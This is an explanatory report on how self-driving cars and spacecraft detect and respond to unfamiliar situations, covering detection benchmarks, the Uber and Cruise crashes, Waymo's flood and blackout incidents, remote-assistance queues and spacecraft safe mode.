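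The same tests show that how well a score works depends heavily on the network it is computed from. With one network, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 26 percent, so unfamiliar points usually got more confident labels than ordinary ones. With another, its AUROC was 79 percent, higher than the energy score's 71 percent. Adding cameras helped in one design, raising the energy score's AUROC from 47 to 75 percent, but hurt in another, lowering it from 71 to 47 percent.

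Speed was less of a problem. Computing a score from a network's output added at most a quarter of a millisecond per frame. The detector with the best FPR95 took a total of 68 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for ten checks a second.

These percentages do not convert into alarms per mile. An FPR95 of 2.51 percent means about 25,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a one-megapixel image. Those pixels might form one large patch or thousands of specks, and the car's software would have to determine which should trigger an alarm. Benchmarks also contain far more strange objects than ordinary roads do, which hides the problem of rare events.

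### The out-of-label hazard challenge

Video adds information about movement. *COOOL* (2024), short for Challenge Of Out-Of-Label, introduced 200 dashcam videos for testing only. The hazards in them include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, as well as ordinary cars and pedestrians.

Thirty-two teams entered a competition based on the videos. Each team's score was its average accuracy at three tasks: determining whether the driver had reacted yet in each frame, picking out which objects were hazards, and identifying what those hazards were. The winner scored 0.573 out of 1, and Picek, Čermák and Hanzl came second with 0.518 (*Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, 2024).

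That entry scored 0.821 for detecting the driver's reaction, 0.570 for finding hazards and 0.162 for naming them. A program that assumed the driver had reacted from the first frame would have scored 0.688 on the first task, so 0.821 is less impressive than it looks. To find hazards, the team used an image classifier and treated everything outside a short list of safe classes as dangerous. They had to put "tank" and "cloud" on the safe list because the classifier often gave those labels to distant or poorly lit vehicles, so the system would have missed a real hazard that looked like a cloud.

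The task was also easier than driving. The organisers supplied boxes around the objects, so the teams did not have to find them, and every video contained at least one hazard. However, the descriptions came from a small 2024 model, and current models would probably do better.

*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the follow-up challenge, which uses about 700 videos and requires a written report of each hazard or accident. Some clips show no incident and should produce no report, so this version can also reveal false alarms.

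### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Hodge and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily unsafe. In their example, a ground robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Its detector may flag a black ceiling as unfamiliar, although the colour has no bearing on collisions. They would prefer detectors that ignore features irrelevant to the task, but building one requires specifying which features matter, which is hard to do for an unforeseen event.

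The opposite error, treating an unfamiliar object as familiar, is more dangerous. An unfamiliar object can share its shape or texture with a familiar one, so its features look normal even though it is a different kind of object. These close cases are much harder to detect than wildly different inputs. Making a detector more sensitive to subtle differences can also make it react to harmless noise.

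The review's other caveats concern the evidence. Most studies measure how novelty affects one learned component, but not how it affects the behaviour of the whole machine. Even at 99 percent accuracy, the remaining 1 percent can include serious hazards. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss unfamiliar situations, and these misses may matter far more than false alarms. Few papers report computing times, and fewer still report the worst case, which is what matters when a car must brake. When a detector is built on a large pretrained model, the model may have seen the supposedly unfamiliar test objects during training.

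An alarm also does not determine how the car should respond. A blurred road sign and a new kind of sign may both trigger the detector but need different responses. Even correct detection may not be enough. A Waymo car, for example, detected floodwater and still drove into it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel. Its sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds earlier, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators reconstructed how the software interpreted her:

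| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
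| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It also treated every object labelled "other" as stationary, so when it could not identify her, it made a definite but wrong prediction that she would stay still. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

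With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in about a year and a half. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact.

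After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car could still have stopped when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on braking.

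Checking whether the car was within its ODD would not have helped, because it was on an approved route, in dry weather and within its permitted speed. The constant relabelling of the object was a better warning sign. A monitor could have counted the changes, kept the object's track, and slowed the car until the label stopped changing. Engineers would still have had to test how often such a monitor slowed the car for harmless objects.

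Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is weak evidence of how the software would handle other surprises, because Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they revised the software.

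## Choosing a safe response on the road

A machine must work out roughly what a new thing is before it can choose a response to it. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that greets hotel guests. The robot should welcome an unknown person with luggage and ask their name, but ignore one without luggage, who may be delivering something. If it sees an animal, it should alert the staff. Confusing these cases would lead the robot to respond wrongly. Such a mistake rarely matters in a hotel lobby, but a self-driving car that misidentifies something on the road can kill someone.

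A car that meets something unfamiliar can usually choose among six responses:

| Response | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Early detection, and enough room behind | The car reaches the hazard anyway, a few seconds later |
| Keep more distance | Free space, and a prediction of where the object will go | The car moves towards a second hazard |
| Stop in lane | Working brakes, and a spot where other drivers can see the car | The car blocks an ambulance, or another vehicle hits it |
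| Pull over | Steering, a correct map of the road edge, and nobody beside or under the car | The car hits or drags someone on the way |
| Reroute | An open road, and room to turn | The detour has the same hazard or leads out of the ODD |
| Leave the area, or stay out of it | A warning in good time | The warning comes too late, or passengers lose their service for nothing |

Slowing down is often a good first response because it makes the others easier. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 13 metres from 20 mph. Slowing down also gives the car more time, which it still has to use to find out more and decide what to do next.

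Cruise, a robotaxi company, graded its cars' responses to their own faults on a five-level scale, according to investigation reports it released (Cruise, 2024). At level 1, a car with a harmless fault keeps working until the end of the shift. At level 2, the car finishes its trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot. At level 3, it pulls over. At level 4, a car that has lost part of its main driving function slows gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. At level 5, a car that has lost all of that function stops quickly in its lane.

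The worse the fault, the less choice the car has about where it stops. This scale covers only faults in the car itself. If the car meets a strange scene while all its parts are working, the software has to choose a response another way.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

Pulling over and stopping in lane are both meant to reach a minimal risk condition. J3016, a set of definitions for automated driving from the engineering society SAE, defines this condition in much the same way as the EU regulation, as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name, and that safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

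The definition of a minimal risk condition covers only the car's final state, not the manoeuvre that gets it there, during which the car may hit someone. It also mentions only crashes, so a car that blocks an ambulance in a narrow street still meets the definition, even if the patient dies.

The definition also doesn't rank stopping places. Developers have to rank them because the danger of being stopped varies so much from place to place. On a fast road, other drivers may run into the car. On a railway crossing or in rising water, the danger grows the longer the car waits. Stopped cars can also trap one another, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. A decision to stop therefore needs as much checking as a decision to drive on.

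### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman and then dragged her while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators after the crash, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes.

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her own signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and its driver fled. The table combines times from Exponent's analysis and Koopman's reconstruction, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

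| Seconds | What happened | How the Cruise software interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | A pedestrian who will be clear of the lane in time |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Her path and the Nissan's may meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Neither will enter the car's lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | It recognises and tracks her only intermittently |
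| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer | Something unknown occupies the road ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | A collision with the side of the car |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | Not yet in an acceptable stopping place |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Pulling over |
| 5.8 | Her body has made a wheel slip | A fault in the car, which requires a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | Stopped |

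The car responded as it did because its software was wrong about which side had been hit. The software inferred where a collision had occurred from the object's last tracked position, which came from the lidar sensors. Just before the impact, these sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

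A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software used a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed where it was, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it moved to reach a better position. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. It ended the manoeuvre because the wheels were turning at different rates, which it treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

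Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person, even when it could not identify what it had hit. That rule was cautious about what the car might have hit, but the designers still let the car drive based on a guess about where the person was.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers a software recall on 950 Cruise vehicles. According to the filing, the software chose whether to pull over or stay still after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in the crash that led to the recall, but this does not show that the new version would choose correctly after a different crash.

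Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, and it was already pulling over when remote assistants connected a few seconds later. Koopman argues that a brief wait would have been justified, despite public pressure to keep cars out of the way.

Koopman is also more critical than Exponent of how the car drove before the impact. Exponent calculated that, to avoid the woman completely, the car would have had to request braking just as she landed in its lane, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, and that it did not react when she was stuck in front of the Nissan.

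These views are compatible. Once she was in the lane, only an instant reaction could have prevented the collision, but a car that had slowed a few seconds earlier would have had more time. Koopman also recommends treating both reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give, since the company commissioned them and blacked out parts of the engineering analysis.

### The San Antonio flood of 20 April 2026

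On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater but drove on. *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026) reports that the flood swept the car away.

Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, 26E026, describes the defect as general. On higher-speed roads, Waymo's cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water. The report leaves the cause blank. The designers may have wanted to avoid stopping on fast roads, where other vehicles might hit the car from behind. The software might also have required more certainty about the water's depth before stopping.

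When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), Waymo had only interim restrictions in place and was still working on a final remedy. Another of its cars got stuck in Atlanta after a downpour that month, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo later updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, and it resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September.

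*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes the opposite problem in San Francisco on 18 November, when a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A bystander who filmed it said the car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half.

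Stopping short of the water was better than driving into it, but the car on Oak Street stopped where others needed to pass. To do better, it would have had to judge how deep the water was in each lane, perhaps by watching other cars drive through, or pull over before it reached the bottleneck.

The Cruise and San Antonio cases need different fixes. Cruise's software could have chosen the emergency stop if it had located the woman correctly, so better sensing under and around the car might have helped. The San Antonio car had already detected the danger, so a more accurate detector would have helped only if the designers had also changed how the car responded to what it detected.

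### Stop or move: a worked decision

A simple calculation shows how certain a car should be before it moves after a collision. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that moving would do 1,000 units of harm if someone is under the car, and none otherwise. Staying still does 1 unit of harm by holding up traffic. If p is the chance that someone is there, then

expected harm of moving = 1,000 × p

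expected harm of staying = 1.

Staying is better whenever p is greater than 1/1,000. If the software estimates a 99 percent chance that nobody is there, p is 1 percent, so moving has an expected harm of 10 and the car should still stay.

More generally, if moving could do harm H and staying costs S, the car should stay whenever p is greater than S/H. With H fixed at 1,000, the answer depends on the place:

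| Place | Expected harm of staying | Stay if the chance of a person there exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet city street | 1 | 0.1% |
| City street with an ambulance waiting behind | 20 | 2% |
| Motorway lane at night | 100 (a 5% chance of a crash that does 2,000 units of harm) | 10% |
| Railway crossing, no train expected soon | 50 (a 1% chance of a crash that does 5,000) | 5% |
| Railway crossing, warning lights flashing | 4,500 (a 90% chance of the same crash) | Never: moving is better |

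If there is a 3 percent chance that someone is under the car, moving has an expected harm of 30. The car should then stay put on either city street, but move off the motorway lane or the crossing. When a train is coming, staying is worse than moving even if someone is certainly under the car, because the train would endanger everyone on board and probably kill that person too.

Other actions can change these numbers. If hazard lights and a warning to other drivers cut the chance of a motorway crash from 5 to 1 percent, the harm of staying falls from 100 to 20, and the car in the example should stay. On a quiet crossing, the operator could ask the railway to hold the trains.

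Waymo does not currently have to make this choice on California freeways. The state barred its cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, after some of them drove into closed construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The car can also wait briefly while a remote assistant checks for a trapped person. Suppose that p is 2 percent on the quiet street, that the delay adds 0.1 units of harm, and that the assistant misses a trapped person one time in a hundred. The car moves if the assistant sees nobody and otherwise stays. The expected harm is 0.1 for the delay, 0.2 for the cases the assistant misses (0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000), and 0.02 for staying when the assistant finds someone. The total is about 0.32, compared with 1 for staying until a crew arrives and 20 for moving at once. The advantage disappears if the assistant takes too long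 to answer or the cameras cannot see under the car.

The decision does not depend heavily on setting the harm at 1,000. If the true figure is 100, the threshold on a quiet street rises to 1 percent, which is still far below the chance that someone is under a car that has just run over a person.

The estimate of p is a bigger weakness, because it comes from the same software that may have misread the scene. Cruise's software had recorded the woman as beside the car. A program using that position would have calculated a very low chance that she was underneath, so the formula's output would have been to move.

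### Cautious defaults and needless stops

Designers can reduce their reliance on such estimates by setting a default. For example, a car that may have hit a person could be required to stay still until someone has checked around and under it, regardless of where the software estimates the person to be. In its letter on the Cruise recall, NHTSA (2023) notes that further movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash, which supports the reasoning behind this rule. A rule triggered by a collision is also easier to test than one triggered by an estimated probability.

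The case for waiting by default is strongest when moving could cause severe, permanent harm, such as a lifelong injury, and waiting would cause only a short delay, such as a lane blocked for a few minutes.

The case against stopping too readily is that small harms add up. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the car may make 999 needless stops for every injury it prevents. That is still worth it if each stop does 1 unit of harm, but this figure assumes that the stops happen separately. In a flood or a power cut, many cars stop in the same hour and block one another's way out, so the hundredth stop may do much more harm than the first. Firefighters were rescuing people from cars in floodwater in San Francisco on the morning of the Oak Street jam, and similar jams could delay such rescues.

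Complaints about needless stops can also lead designers to go too far in avoiding them. Before the crash, Cruise's cars had repeatedly stopped in the road and obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of these stops may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over so quickly, although he infers this motive rather than documenting it.

No single default response works everywhere. A car that has touched a person on a city street should normally stay where it is, while one that has stalled for no clear reason on a railway crossing should try to get off the tracks. Both rules apply if a car hits someone on a crossing. The designers need to write down beforehand which rule takes priority, because there will be no time to consult them.

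Operators can avoid many of these decisions by taking their cars off the road before conditions get bad. Waymo reduced its San Francisco fleet ahead of the storm on 18 November but did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then the car on Oak Street had been blocking traffic for more than half an hour. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that the company stopped its whole San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms. This kept the cars off flooded streets and stopped them from blocking traffic, but passengers had to find other transport in the rain.

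## Asking a person for help

A self-driving car in trouble on the road can ask a person what to do. In remote assistance, a distant helper gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. In letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, seven US companies described how they use these helpers.

### What the car asks and what the helper may answer

A request usually begins when the driving software encounters something ambiguous. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of the seven letters, gives the example of an unusual road closure in front of one of Aurora's driverless trucks.

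When a Motional robotaxi encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup area, it stops and sends a proposed plan to a human helper. The helper can see through the car's outside cameras and sensors but not into the cabin. They approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The software then checks the road again and moves the car only if it finds the path clear. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6 percent because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

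Waymo's helpers handle requests that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and they need a separate certificate for each type. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a helper responds. It also sends some requests as an extra check when it could confidently proceed without help.

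All seven companies say the software stays responsible for the manoeuvre and can reject bad advice. Most also say a car that loses its connection will pull over or stop safely by itself.

Helpers also deal with the aftermath of crashes. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, it stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a helper in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. In its letter, however, Waymo describes a design in which a car that detects a collision pulls over whether or not a helper has confirmed the collision. The Cruise car dragged a woman when it pulled over in this way, so the design is safe only if the car can first rule out a person underneath.

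The letters and follow-up answers, which Markey's staff compared in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, give these details:

| Company | Where the helpers work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Signal delay, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool used only in training so far | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
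| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas, Pittsburgh | No | Not given |

Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half were in the Philippines, but only US staff handle collisions and other emergencies. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles request help.

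### Remote driving and Mars rovers

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a video link. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make this dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about 4 metres in that time. Tesla limits the risk by letting its staff take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving.

Nobody has established a similar limit for advice. Waymo's longer delay from the Philippines, a quarter of a second, matters little to a stationary car that will check the road again before moving, though Markey's office treats it as a serious risk. The delay matters more if the answer can quickly go out of date, as when a police officer is waving traffic through. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so most of that time is probably spent assigning the request and waiting while the helper thinks.

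A rover on Mars cannot get live help because even an instant reply would arrive 6 to 44 minutes after the question. Engineers instead send it a list of commands for the day, and its own software has to notice hazards. The tools for helping rovers and cars can still be similar. Nissan developed a system in which a helper draws a path on a screen for a car to follow, and *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) reports that NASA's software for supervising robots on other planets inspired it. A drawn path suits both rovers and cars because they can steer themselves.

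### The San Francisco power cut

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a fire at a substation and affected about 130,000 customers. The utility, PG&E, dates the start of the main outage to 1:09 p.m. and its peak to two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

- **From noon:** Some traffic signals were dark, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for several hours.
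- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests to confirm that it was safe to cross rose far above normal, and the helpers fell behind.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended its service and sped up the recall.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals.

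SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of stops, and many cars stopped more than once. Waymo says ordinary traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops. But the figure counts a two-minute stop the same as a one-hour stop, and Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). According to SFCTA, there were at least three. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

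The telephone line for emergency crews also failed. City staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor eventually reached Waymo's executives himself.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts first suspected the cars had lost their phone connection. Waymo instead blames the number of requests. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor management of the queue could have made the delays longer than a shortage of helpers would. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A helper who answered the front car first might have freed several, but a system that treats every car separately would not identify which car was in front.

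Smith also questions whether such cars should be classified as level 4. Under SAE's scheme, a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help. If a car pauses in a live lane until someone answers, and a human driver would not have paused there, Smith says the car is arguably only level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

### How the queue grows

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars shares ten helpers, and each request takes 30 seconds. One helper can answer 120 requests an hour, so ten can answer 1,200. These numbers are invented, but the method is standard. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses the Erlang C formula from telephone call centres, which gives the chance that a caller has to wait:

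P = B / (S + B), where B = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A) and S = Σ Aᵏ / k! for k from 0 to N − 1.

N is the number of helpers. A is the number of requests an hour divided by the number one helper can answer in an hour. One helper can answer 120 requests an hour, so at 500 requests an hour, A = 500/120 ≈ 4.2.

| Requests an hour | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | Under a tenth of a second |
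| 1,100 | 72% | 26 seconds |
| 2,000 | Certain, once the queue has formed | Grows with the queue |

At 2,000 requests an hour, the helpers fall behind by 800 in the first hour, and the next car to ask would wait 40 minutes. That assumes requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car sends no new ones. If each moving car asks twice an hour and b cars are waiting, the backlog changes by

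2 × (1,000 − b) − 1,200 = 800 − 2b cars an hour.

The backlog is then about 350 cars after an hour and levels off at 400. At that level the wait is 20 minutes, about as long as it takes to send a question to Mars and get an answer when the planet is at a moderate distance from Earth. The queue stops growing only because two-fifths of the fleet is stuck. In a real city it might keep growing, since stopped cars cause jams that lead other cars to ask for help.

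The staffing looked generous on the assumption that surprises arrive independently. If 1,000 cars run into trouble at unrelated times and together average 500 requests an hour, the hourly number will nearly always fall between 430 and 570. Chance alone would almost never produce 2,000, but a power cut can, because hundreds of cars face the same problem at once.

In Goodall's much larger example, all driving in the United States is automated and each car needs five minutes of help every 397 hours. Working in shifts, 19,072 helpers could support the whole country. But if something stopped the cars from driving themselves in Boston alone, about 147,000 cars would need a helper at the same moment. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 tests and is out of date, but even if cars now need help less often, many could still need it at once.

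A shortage of helpers may not fully explain what happened in San Francisco. If Waymo had about 70 on duty, as it did two months later, and each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered 8,400 an hour. The cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals that whole day, so one request at each would not have been too many for them to handle. Perhaps requests took much longer, cars sent repeated requests, or only some helpers had the right certificate. Waymo has not published the figures that would settle this, but the calculation gives some support to Smith's suspicion about the queue. Koopman, too, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025).

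### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert that goes off when requests for help with dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. At the city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described a system for handling the most urgent problems first and more training for the staff who answer the emergency line. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

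These measures work much better when they start early. In the invented fleet, halving the requests at the start of the power cut would leave at most 1,000 an hour, which ten helpers can manage. If the requests were halved only after 400 cars were waiting, the queue would still last more than an hour. Waymo's cars had been meeting dark signals for about five hours before its helpers fell behind, so an early warning was possible. But the blackout marking only helps with power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could lead hundreds of cars to request help with a problem that nobody has prepared them for.

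A helper could also handle several requests at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, found this feasible within limits, but its participants were alert and rested, unlike staff hours into an emergency.

Daw and colleagues discuss having the car ask for help earlier. As it approaches an uncertain situation, a computer simulates several ways the situation might develop, and a group of helpers responds to each one before the car arrives. This could remove the wait for help on an ordinary day. But if each request became five questions that took 30 seconds each to answer, even 500 requests an hour would be too many for the ten helpers.

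### A wrong answer in Austin

A helper can answer promptly and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law requires, and asked a helper in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars were passing stopped school buses.

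The investigators have not yet explained the helper's mistake. Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. A slow connection was probably not the cause, because the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past. Watching other drivers would not have helped the car, since five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

Markey's office argues that the event casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is most believable when the software can check the advice itself. If a helper suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin, the car requested help with what its software could not determine confidently, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*,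 argues that the robotaxi and its helper need to be acceptably safe as a combined system.

One remedy would be to ask a second helper only when the first answer would let the car proceed. A wrong "no" about a school bus could kill a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would only delay the car briefly. If each helper wrongly says "no" once in 100 times and their mistakes are independent, both will do so once in 10,000 times. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake, and the extra questions would lengthen the queue in an emergency.

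Nobody outside the companies can tell how often helpers are wrong. Markey asked the companies to list every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none, while Waymo and May Mobility declined to answer, calling the information confidential.

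## Putting a spacecraft into safe mode

A car that loses contact with its remote helpers can pull over until someone drives out to it, but a spacecraft is out of reach and has to keep working until engineers on Earth find out what went wrong. Its fault protection functions detect problems and respond without waiting for instructions from Earth. If nothing more specific works, they put the spacecraft into safe mode, a state of reduced activity that keeps it powered, at a safe temperature and able to communicate.

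NASA (2012) defines the main terms in a draft handbook on fault management. A failure is the "unacceptable performance of an intended function", and a fault is its physical or logical cause. The time to criticality is how long a failure's effects take to do irrevocable harm to the mission's goals. For example, a switch might stick and leave a heater warming a fuel tank. The stuck switch is the fault, the loss of temperature control is the failure, and the time to criticality is how long the heat takes to ruin the tank.

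### From a bad reading to safe mode

Suppose the tank starts at 20°C, warms by 2°C a minute and fails at 50°C, which gives a time to criticality of 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, but the steps follow the usual practice at JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as described by Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*:

1. **A measurement crosses a limit.** After 10 minutes the tank passes 40°C, the limit that engineers set for it.
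2. **A counter confirms that the problem persists.** The software reads the sensor every ten seconds and acts only after six high readings in a row, so a single bad reading has no effect. This takes about a minute.
3. **A local response runs.** The software cuts power to the heater and turns on a spare. If that works, the rest of the craft carries on as before.
4. **Safe mode begins if the trouble continues.** The craft drops its stored list of commands, turns off everything it can do without and points its solar panels at the Sun. It switches to a low-gain antenna, which is slow but has a wide beam and so needs only rough pointing towards Earth. Then it waits for commands.

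With the limit at 40°C, the local response starts after about 11 minutes, leaving four minutes for any further action. A limit of 48°C would be too high, because the counter would finish just as the tank failed. A limit of 25°C would be too low if sunlight could warm the tank that much during an ordinary turn.

A spacecraft should normally be able to stay in safe mode for at least two weeks without help, according to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995). If the aims of safe mode conflict, protecting the hardware comes first, then receiving commands, then sending data. If a fault response stops a routine command list, the spacecraft should not restart the list by itself.

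Two other responses deal with problems that could defeat safe mode. If the voltage drops across the whole craft, the power system switches off equipment before the main computer loses its memory. If commands stop arriving from Earth, a command-loss response tries to restore the radio link. Morgan explains that most responses eventually switch themselves off to prevent endless loops after a false alarm, but this one keeps running until a command gets through.

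### Why it can handle causes nobody listed

Fault protection mostly reacts to effects rather than causes. Commands might stop arriving because a ground antenna has broken, the craft is pointing the wrong way, or an operator has turned off its receiver by mistake. The craft usually cannot tell which, but its command-loss response is the same in each case. A craft with enough power, a tolerable temperature and a working radio can survive most problems long enough for people to diagnose them, so NASA's handbook recommends safe mode, which for a rover includes stopping, as the default for any detected failure that has no response of its own.

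Safe mode can help only if the problem affects something the craft measures, so a camera that returns slightly wrong colours would probably never trigger it. The parts that safe mode relies on must also still work. Unlike a stopped car, which stays stopped with little effort, a spacecraft has to keep its panels towards the Sun and its equipment warm.

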